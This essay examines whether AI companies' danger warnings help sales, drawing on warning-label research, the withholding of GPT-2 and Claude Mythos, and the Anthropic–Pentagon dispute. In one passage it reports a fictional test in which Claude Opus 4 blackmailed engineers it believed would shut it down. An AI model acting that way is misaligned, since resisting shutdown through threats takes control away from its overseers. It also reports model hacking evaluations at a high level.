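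Airlines lose surprisingly few passengers even after fatal crashes. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, compared demand after accidents with the demand an airline could otherwise have expected. The study covered 74 fatal accidents, according to *Fear of Flying?*, a review of the research by Rose (1991). It found almost no effect before 1978, when the United States deregulated its airlines. After 13 later accidents, the airlines involved lost an average of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic over four months, mostly in the first two. The estimate rests on few accidents and is at best marginally significant. The airlines may also have cut fares to win passengers back, which would hide part of the fall in demand.

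Passengers reacted more strongly in Taiwan. Savage cites a study by Wong and Yeh of accidents between 1981 and 1999, which found that the airline that had the accident lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for two and a half months. Other airlines temporarily lost 5%.

This evidence applies only loosely to AI. A warning predicts harm that may never happen, so it should frighten away fewer buyers than a crash does. If so, AI companies can probably talk about danger without losing many customers, but that does not mean they gain any. Richard Seymour's remark in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that talk of extinction "hasn't hurt business" would be true even if such talk had no effect on sales. The Taiwanese figures suggest that a serious accident at one AI company would also drive customers away from its rivals.

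### Warning labels

Experiments with other products show that warnings sometimes attract people, though usually for reasons unrelated to the product's power. Psychologists say a warning may make a product "tainted fruit", which people avoid because it might harm them, or "forbidden fruit", which they want more because they resent being told what to do.

Brad Bushman and Angela Stack tested both ideas in 1996 with labels on violent television programmes. Wren summarises their three experiments in *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*. In the first, warning labels increased interest in the programmes, especially when the warning came from the Surgeon General, the US government's senior public health official. In the second, the labels had this effect particularly on people whose questionnaire answers showed that they disliked being told what to do. In the third, a label advising viewers to use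 discretion attracted more interest than one that only mentioned violence.

The result was different for food. Bushman (1998), in *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption*, offered 360 students a choice of full-fat, reduced-fat and fat-free cream cheese. A third saw the fat content and a warning from the Surgeon General about heart disease, a third saw only the fat content, and a third saw no label. Students who saw the warning chose lower-fat cheese than those who saw no label, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the fat content alone had almost as large an effect.

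Bushman concluded that warnings made people want the fatty cheese more, which goes beyond the data. Students who saw the warning wanted it slightly more than those who saw only the fat content, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. They wanted it no more than students who saw no label.

Bushman had expected students to obey the warning about fat because people know that it can clog their own arteries, whereas they often believe that television violence harms only other viewers. Similarly, in the Bayesian example, danger attracts buyers only when others bear it. But rebellion against authority probably explains few purchases of AI, because developers that warn about their models don't usually tell customers to avoid them, and purchasing managers have little reason to feel defiant. *Litmus Test of the Forbidden Fruit Effect* (Gosselt et al., 2012) reviews research that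 found the effect in children and adolescents aged 8 to 17, which is weak evidence about corporate buyers.

### Admitting a flaw

A warning can also make an advertisement more believable. In *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013) showed 71 smokers an advertisement for an unfamiliar brand of cigarettes, with or without a health warning. The smokers could order packs at $2 each, for delivery either within a day or in three months. In a second study, 74 women saw an advertisement for an artificial sweetener, again with or without a warning, and could buy it either immediately or two weeks later.

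| Product | Timing | Average bought with warning | Average bought without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes (packs) | Delivery within a day | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| Cigarettes (packs) | Delivery in three months | 5.16 | 0.87 |
| Sweetener (packages) | Offer straight after the advertisement | 0.33 | 5.50 |
| Sweetener (packages) | Offer two weeks later | 2.92 | 0.80 |

The warning reduced immediate purchases but increased delayed ones. Steinhart and colleagues explain that, with distance in time, people think less about particular side effects and more about the advertisement's frankness. They tested this on 76 men, using two versions of an advertisement for a hair-loss medicine, only one of which mentioned weight gain. At first the men trusted the version with the warning no more than the other. Two weeks later they rated its trustworthiness 4.88 out of 7, against 3.35 for the version without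 the warning.

These results need more support because each group had about 20 people or fewer. Among the smokers who saw the warning and faced a long wait, orders varied so much that a few large ones may account for much of the average.

The experiments with cigarettes and medicines show that a warning can increase sales even when the danger falls on the buyer. The warning makes the seller more credible without suggesting that the product is stronger. AI companies could benefit in the same way. A business may hear a warning in September and sign a contract in January, and a system card describes a model's risks beside its abilities, much as the advertisements did for their products. But the effect depends on customers treating the danger as secondary, and that is harder when the danger is human extinction than when it is weight gain. The details of the warning also need time to fade, and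 new warnings about AI appear almost every week.

Martin Eisend's *Two-Sided Advertising* (2006) pooled earlier experiments on advertisements that admit a drawback, and found that the admission tends to make the advertiser more credible. Admissions probably help most when the flaw implies a strength, as when an ice-cream maker concedes that its product is fattening. A company that calls its AI too powerful is admitting a flaw of this kind. AI companies may also benefit because nobody forces their executives to predict disaster. Steinhart and colleagues thought a voluntary warning might work differently from a compulsory one, but they could not find out because most of their participants did not believe a company would warn them voluntarily.

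### Scarcity

Developers sometimes follow a danger warning with a restricted release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, and scarcity can suggest quality. Economists have tried to explain why a company with more customers than it can serve would not raise its price instead. *The Making of a "Hot Product"* (Stock and Balachander, 2005) uses a game-theoretic model to show that the seller of a good product may earn more by turning some customers away, because scarcity convinces people who do not know the product's quality that it is good. The strategy works best when good products cost little more to make than bad ones, buyers would pay little for a bad one, and a moderate number of customers already know the product's quality.

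Some of this fits a restricted release. The selected users learn how good the model is while everyone else can only guess, and businesses will not pay much for a second-rate model. But Stock and Balachander use their model to explain scarcity in discretionary and specialty goods, and say sellers do not usually create scarcity for products that are new to the world. A frontier model could belong to either group, since it may be an improved version of a familiar chatbot or do things no software has done before. Stock and Balachander also treat scarcity as a deliberate marketing choice, so their model cannot be used to tell whether a developer wants to seem exclusive or is worried about misuse.

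### Criti-hype and the sales pitch

Critics of AI companies can also help advertise the technology. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, calls this "criti-hype", and discussed it in an interview for Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. These critics accept what promoters say about a technology's power but predict terrible results instead of wonderful ones. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* gives an earlier example from the journalist Joseph Bernstein. People who blamed the data firm Cambridge Analytica for Brexit and Donald Trump's election in 2016 were supporting Facebook's sales pitch, since advertisers want a platform that can change people's minds. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which Vinsel also complains that academics who condemn the harms of technology prefer to study fashionable inventions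 that few people use yet.

A critic who repeats a company's warning adds no evidence, so by Bayes' rule a buyer who has already heard the warning should still put the chance of a top-tier model at 63%. A buyer who mistakes the repetition for a second, independent finding will raise the estimate to 87% and value the model at 92. But critics who have tested a model themselves do add evidence, and a buyer is right to take account of it. Vinsel's argument therefore applies better to commentators who rely on press releases than to outside evaluators such as METR.

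Others accuse the companies of doing this deliberately. Techdirt quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote that a company needn't worry about scaring customers when it is selling "the fearsome power that your service promises". Without addressing motive, Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, argues that the companies need a strong pitch because they have spent so much. Their investments will pay off only if people use AI in every part of their working and private lives, and people will agree to that only if they think the technology is extraordinarily good.

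But some of Serazio's own research casts doubt on whether danger sells AI to the public. In a study of more than seventy recent television commercials for AI, Serazio found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials suggest using AI to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. If danger appealed to ordinary consumers, companies would presumably mention it in their advertisements. They may think that it appeals to investors or large businesses, but then the sales pitch has a narrower audience than the critics claim.

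Fear may also make people distrust the product. Gioino cites two polls of Americans. In a Gallup survey, nearly half of adults under 30 said that AI does more harm than good, a sharp rise on the year before. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than three-quarters of respondents said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes. Neither poll shows that the companies' warnings caused these views, and Amodei denied in August 2026 that they had. He argued that people think badly of AI because the industry has not yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases. Use of AI kept rising even though trust remained low.

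Distrust can therefore hurt AI companies without reducing their sales, because people who use AI every day at work can still vote for politicians who promise to restrict it. Researchers have found that the more people dread a risk, the less willing society is to tolerate it. In a 1978 survey of 30 common risks that Savage describes, commercial aviation aroused the most dread, well ahead of handguns and motorcycles.

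## Models withheld as too dangerous: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019, and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In the seven years between, no other major developer called a model too dangerous for the public, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. OpenAI later released GPT-2 in full, and Anthropic released a version of Mythos with safeguards, so the warnings can now be compared with what followed.

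### What the companies withheld, and why

OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes. At first it released only the smallest, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It withheld the larger versions, which had up to 1.5 billion, because it feared people would use them to produce fake news or spam, Futurism recounted. Larger models tend to write more coherently, so OpenAI wanted to learn from the smaller ones before releasing the rest, VentureBeat reported.

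In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic attributed its decision to withhold Claude Mythos largely to the model's skill at finding unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and working out how to exploit them. In the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that such abilities would soon spread to other models and that the consequences for economies and national security "could be severe". Anthropic was less worried about other dangers in the system card. It concluded that catastrophic risks remained low and said in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model.

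Most of OpenAI's evidence came from outside researchers in the months after the warning. In a Cornell University study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had helped select the samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

Anthropic published more at the start. It announced that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. It described only flaws that developers had already fixed, because details of the others would have helped attackers. For many of the unfixed flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, which is a digital fingerprint of its report. Outsiders can later use the hash to confirm that Anthropic had the report in April, but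 not that the report is correct.

### Who got access, and at what price

OpenAI shared the full GPT-2 with four research partners, at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. It also drew up a non-commercial agreement for sharing models. It eventually let anyone download GPT-2 for free, so any benefit it got from the publicity did not come from selling the model.

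Anthropic did sell access to Mythos, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme began with eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free usage ran out, participants would pay per token, the small unit of text AI companies use to measure usage. LLM Stats calculated that Mythos cost five times as much as Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model on general sale at the time.

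| Model | Date | Who could use it | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before April 2026 | The public | $5 / $25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Selected organisations | $25 / $125 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | The public, with safeguards | $10 / $50 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Selected organisations | $10 / $50 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Vetted organisations | From $8 / $40 |

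### Official reaction and later release

Governments took the Mythos warning seriously. *A Model Too Powerful to Release* (Forrest, 2026) reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called an emergency meeting with the leaders of large American banks and held a separate call with technology companies. German banks consulted the authorities, and the Bank of England said it had stepped up its testing of AI risks. The response to GPT-2 was milder, although OpenAI testified to Congress about synthetic media in June 2019.

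OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months. The 355-million-parameter version came out in May 2019 and the 774-million version in August. By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. The full 1.5-billion version followed on 5 November (Synced, *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model*, 2019). Other developers had released larger models since August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

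Anthropic waited two months, then released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos but passes most risky questions about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic told Nolan (2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*) that, in early data, at least 95% of sessions never used the weaker model. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview received Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*). US export controls later interrupted access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it for a set of American organisations once the government approved. By October, security professionals could apply for three levels of access.

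### Were the warnings accurate?

GPT-2 turned out to be less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, at least in its first nine months. In November 2019 OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it said it could not know of every threat. Withholding the full model probably did little to prevent misuse, because several groups already had their own copies and the 774-million-parameter version, public since August, wrote almost as convincingly. Readers in Cornell's tests gave the smaller model's texts an average credibility score of 6.72 out of 10, compared with 6.91 for the full model's.

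Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the staged release but doubted "whether all the fanfare was warranted", MIT Technology Review reported. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the staged release as practice for more powerful systems, since the field had no earlier examples to learn from. If practice was the aim, OpenAI could have explained this without making the model sound so threatening.

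The warning about Mythos has held up better. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had early access. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at the same simulation and also solved a second one that the first version had failed to solve.

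These networks were easy targets, and Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the test to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. The networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

The critic Gary Marcus had raised a similar objection a day after the launch, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He pointed out that Anthropic had tested the model with sandboxing turned off. Sandboxing confines a program so that an attacker who breaks into it cannot reach the rest of the computer. He added that freely downloadable models could do a fair amount of the same work in simplified form, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models.

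Marcus was right that the tests were easier than real attacks, but "incremental" understates the change. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

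But the institute found that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos, scoring 71.4% on expert tasks against 68.6% for Mythos (a little below Mythos's April score), according to gentic.news. GPT-5.5 completed the network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI had made it generally available about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. The release confirmed Anthropic's prediction that the ability would spread, but it also meant that withholding Mythos gave defenders little extra time, except to the extent that OpenAI's safeguards worked.

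In December the AI Security Institute published a much harder test. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network whose design had passed a security review and which had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that the pace of progress surprised the institute.

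The December result largely answers the objection that AI models can break into only badly protected systems. However, the institute had turned off OpenAI's safeguards, and it reported in an accompanying blog post that the network had no active defenders and that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Because the models were OpenAI's, the result supports Anthropic's forecast of where AI was heading more than its claims about Mythos in April.

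Whether the fallout will be "severe" is still uncertain. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that defenders should take Mythos seriously but expect far less harm than in the worst-case scenarios. No catastrophe had occurred by June, but that did not settle the question, because Anthropic had kept the unguarded model from the public and its partners were repairing their software.

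### False positives

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had published no false-positive rate and no comparison with existing automated security tools. A program that reports thousands of flaws is much less useful if most of the reports are false. Khlaaf also argued that the restricted release supported Anthropic's "safety first" image while preventing independent experts from checking its claims.

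Anthropic supplied part of the missing evidence six weeks after the launch. Its update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos had found 6,202 open-source software flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of them. They judged 1,587 real, so about one in eleven was a false alarm. They agreed with the severity rating for only 1,094, or 62% of those checked. If they checked the most promising findings first, the results for the rest will be worse.

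A later audit, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), was less favourable. It examined Anthropic's public ledger almost five months after the launch, when the company claimed 26,153 findings. Only 2,736 had reached the ledger, and developers had fixed 202 of those. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Garrity doubted the low false-positive rate because more findings in the ledger had been withdrawn or duplicated (247) than fixed. That comparison is rather harsh, since fixing a flaw takes longer than rejecting a report, and the 247 were only 9% of the ledger. But most of the other findings were still unfixed, and some may also prove wrong.

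A comparison of Mythos with conventional tools is still largely missing. Anthropic's update mostly compared it with other AI models. For example, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Results from Mozilla and the AI Security Institute show that some outsiders could check the model, but Anthropic chose them. The June release did not fully solve the problem Khlaaf raised, because Fable 5 blocks many of the abilities that an independent security researcher would want to test.

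In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier calls the project "a fantastic PR move". He accepts that Mythos finds many flaws, some of them dangerous, but denies that it is better at this than other models. The results for GPT-5.5 support his denial from late April onwards, but not at launch.

### Timing and the charge of marketing

When Anthropic released Fable 5, Marcus's *The revenge of Claude Mythos* described the company's method as "scare, hype, release". Marcus noted that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who both later moved to Anthropic, had helped write the GPT-2 announcement. He also found it suspicious that Mythos was no longer too dangerous to release just as customers were beginning to limit their spending on AI. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson sympathised with the cynics but thought Fable was a very impressive model.

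The timing partly supports Marcus. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. It released Fable 5 eighteen days later, just over a week after it had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company had become more confident in its safeguards.

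But Anthropic had said in April, and repeated in May, that it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had suitable safeguards, so the release was not a reversal. The public model blocks dangerous requests, and the less restricted version remained limited to selected users. The disagreement is therefore about whether the safeguards improved enough in eighteen days, which outsiders could not judge from the announcement.

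Altman, whose company OpenAI competes with Anthropic, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes him comparing Anthropic to a company that builds a bomb and then offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". At first, the comparison had the direction of payment backwards, because Anthropic was giving away usage worth $100 million. It better describes the next stage, when partners who had come to rely on Mythos would have to pay for it. Altman also said OpenAI would favour broader access, but OpenAI was already restricting one of its own models.

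David Sacks, who in 2025 accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, sees a pattern of the company releasing frightening studies when it launches models. He cites a test in which Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail. Anthropic reported the result when it launched the model in May 2025. The scenario was fictional, and the model threatened engineers it believed were planning to shut it down (Nolan, 2025, *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*).

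Such timing has an innocent explanation, since a developer that publishes its safety tests with each model will publish any alarming results on launch day. But Sacks is right that Anthropic wanted the study to make an impression. Willison (2026) quotes a member of its alignment team saying the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". That suggests an attempt to influence regulation more than sales, and few customers would want a blackmailing assistant. Someone who sincerely feared misaligned AI would also want vivid evidence to show legislators.

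### Four possible reasons for restricting Mythos

The need to give defenders time to patch their software explains who got Mythos first better than it explains why Anthropic ended the restriction when it did. Anthropic chose partners who maintain important programs and limited them to security work, which fits that aim. The aim would also have meant waiting until most of the flaws were fixed, but by 22 May developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. In June the company justified the wider release by its safeguards, not by progress on repairs.

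A shortage of computing power might also explain the limited release. A company that could not serve everyone would limit access, charge a high price and expand once the model became cheaper to run. The price fell by 60% between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. But a shortage would not explain why partners were forbidden to use the model for other work, and $100 million of free usage is equivalent to 800 billion output tokens at the April price, which is a lot for a company with little spare capacity to give away.

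A shortage of computers would also affect how much credit Anthropic deserves for waiting. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (80,000 Hours, 2026) estimates that withholding the model cost Anthropic billions in revenue, but Anthropic lost only the sales it had enough computers to supply.

Price discrimination means charging customers different prices according to what they are willing to pay, as publishers do when they release a hardback months before the paperback. Anthropic's pricing does not fit this pattern, although its prices were $25 and $125 for selected organisations in April and $10 and $50 for the public in June. The selected organisations had free credits, and in June Anthropic charged them the same for Mythos 5 as it charged the public for Fable 5. A company trying to get the most from its keenest customers would have charged them more for Mythos 5, which was the less restricted model.

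The publicity around Claude Mythos is weak evidence of Anthropic's motive, because withholding a powerful model would attract attention whatever the reason. Swire called the announcement "a PR success, if nothing else". But a company seeking publicity would be expected to leave out anything reassuring, and the system card included both the reassuring judgement about catastrophic risk and the admission that Anthropic's own policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic also did not fully control the timing, because a data leak had revealed the model's existence in March.

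OpenAI also restricted access to its cyber models, although its chief executive dismissed Anthropic's restriction as marketing. It began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, two months before the Mythos announcement. OpenAI checked the identity of security professionals before relaxing some of its models' safeguards for them, and offered $10 million in credits for defensive work. A week after the Mythos launch, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions, for vetted users only. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

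OpenAI's April expansion may have been a response to Anthropic, but its February programme could not have been. OpenAI also described its ordinary models as safe enough for broad release, so it was not using the restriction to make them sound frightening. This makes a genuine security motive more plausible for both companies, although it does not explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release while OpenAI kept selling its general models. By June Anthropic had adopted much the same arrangement as OpenAI, with a safeguarded model for the public and a less restricted one for vetted users.

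OpenAI later issued a similar warning. Before releasing Astra, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the level in its safety framework at which a model can attack many well-protected systems without human help. It still released Astra to the public, with stronger safeguards. OpenAI reported that in its tests of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

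## What buyers do: app downloads, surveys and company purchases

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government stopped buying from Anthropic, and OpenAI signed a military contract in its place. Both companies sell chatbots to the public, so the dispute is the closest thing to a natural experiment on how customers respond to a company's stance on safety.

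### The Pentagon dispute

*Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic had been the only one of its peers with approval for classified systems, and that the Pentagon deal OpenAI took over was worth up to $200 million. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) draws its account of the events from a court opinion. In January, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

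President Trump ordered federal agencies to drop Claude the next day, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. In early March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and his department set itself a 180-day limit for removing Anthropic's products.

Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that the Pentagon had agreed to limits with OpenAI similar to the ones Anthropic wanted. Customers who switched were probably reacting less to the contract terms than to seeing Anthropic lose business over a principle and OpenAI take that business.

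### The rush to Claude

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from the market research firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app rose 295% from Friday's level. Claude's US downloads doubled in two days, rising 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday. On Monday 2 March, they overtook ChatGPT's for the first time. A second firm, Appfigures, put that day's totals at about 149,000 for Claude and 124,000 for ChatGPT, according to AI News Hub's *Claude App Downloads Jump as Anthropic’s Pentagon Clash Draws Attention* (2026).

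| US change from the previous day | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Friday 27 February | +14% | +37% |
| Downloads, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +51% |
| Daily users, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +5% |
| Daily users, Sunday 1 March | −5% | +8% |

These percentages make the shift look larger than it was. If one ChatGPT user in a thousand deletes the app on a normal day, about four in a thousand did so that Saturday. Sensor Tower found that ChatGPT's daily users were only 2% below the previous week, so some of the weekend fall was probably routine. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times the size of Claude's, so 2% of it would outnumber all of Claude's mobile users. Figures from another firm, Similarweb, published by the news site KQ2, imply a smaller gap of at least ten to one in daily app use.

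Claude had been gaining popularity before the dispute. Sensor Tower ranked it 124th in Apple's US app chart on 28 January. Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT, and on 13 February Claude entered the top ten for the first time. But Sensor Tower's rankings imply that it had fallen below 20th by 22 February, six days before it reached first place, so the advertisements cannot easily explain the final jump.

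### How long the shift lasted

9to5Mac reported that ChatGPT was back at the top of Apple's chart by about 9 March. But download charts measure new interest, and many people who had tried Claude kept using it. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) estimates that Claude's share of daily users among the seven leading chatbot apps rose from about 4% in February to 10% in March.

ChatGPT's share fell to 38.7% in March, its fourth monthly fall in a row, so the decline began well before the dispute. Its downloads still rose 8% that month. AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Uninstall Rate Up 132% Year Over Year as Competition Bites* cites Sensor Tower figures showing uninstalls 413% above the previous year's level in March and 132% above it in April. The anger seems to have faded, though the yearly comparison is hard to interpret because ChatGPT had far more users to lose than a year earlier. Despite its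 loss of market share that spring, ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in May, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

Increases in spending are harder to attribute to the dispute. Claude's in-app revenue jumped 28% on the Friday and another 25% on the Saturday. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that the number of consumers paying for Claude grew 75% between January and June, based on the data firm Indagari's analysis of card payments by about 28 million Americans. But EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* dates the steepest rise to the weeks from late January through February. That period was mostly before the refusal, and it included the Super Bowl and several product launches as well as early coverage of the standoff.

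### Why people switched

Many people who left ChatGPT had reasons unrelated to safety. Axios reported that some pointed on social media to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Trump. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* found some boycotters complaining about Trump, data privacy, the treatment of artists and data centres' water use, and others who simply enjoyed seeing OpenAI in trouble. Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI's hurried deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

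Dislike of OpenAI cannot be the whole explanation. People who only wanted to punish it could have switched to Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, but Gemini's US downloads rose only 9%. Download figures cannot show whether people were also attracted by Anthropic's principles or merely saw Claude mentioned in news reports about the dispute.

The episode is also poor evidence that danger warnings sell products. Anthropic turned down a contract; it did not warn customers that Claude might be dangerous to the world. One of Amodei's reasons for refusing was that today's AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". If people buy AI because warnings make it sound powerful, this admission of its limits should have put them off.

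Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, thinks Anthropic's earlier claims influenced another buyer, the Pentagon. She told the Associated Press that Anthropic had led the industry in "ridiculous hype" and then wanted to be realistic once the military took it seriously (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*). She put equal blame on Anthropic and on a department that had dismissed the staff who would have advised it better. This is an expert's opinion, and confirming it would require the department's procurement records.

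### What the refusal cost

Anthropic would need about 830,000 extra subscribers paying $20 a month for a year to replace $200 million in revenue. It also stood to lose more than the contract. In March its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk from defence work alone. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quotes Rao saying the loss across the whole business could reach "multiple billions". According to ArcaMax, a news syndicator, a lawyer for Anthropic said that more than 100 business customers had expressed doubts about continuing and that a financial company had paused talks over a $50 million contract.

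Anthropic was seeking an injunction when it gave these figures, so it had a strong incentive to choose high ones. Its annualised revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the start of June, Particle News reported, so any sales it lost over the dispute were small compared with its growth. The revenue figures do not show that the refusal increased revenue overall, because revenue might have grown even faster without the blacklisting.

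The litigation was still going on nine months later. Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, and on 27 March a judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's ban. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the supply-chain designation while it considered the second case (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). In August the San Francisco court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

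The Washington court reached the opposite result on 25 September, upholding a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote in late November that the court probably would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

The refusal compares well with most AI companies' safety pledges as a signal of sincerity, because Anthropic kept to its terms after the government threatened it. Gaining app downloads would have been a weak commercial reason to do so. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) estimates that businesses and other organisations supply 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and those were the customers the blacklisting was most likely to frighten. But Anthropic may also have wanted to keep its staff, many of whom joined because of its principles,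 so it could still have acted out of self-interest.

### What people say and what they pay

Surveys can measure attitudes to safety directly, but not purchases. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023 and found broad support for regulating AI. Support for slowing or banning the technology was lower among people who trusted AI companies more and higher among people who saw greater risks. A company that appears trustworthy may therefore gain some political protection even if its sales don't rise. Its rivals would share that protection, since rules usually apply to the whole industry. The survey cannot establish that trust reduces support for restrictions, because people who like AI for other reasons may both trust its makers and oppose them.

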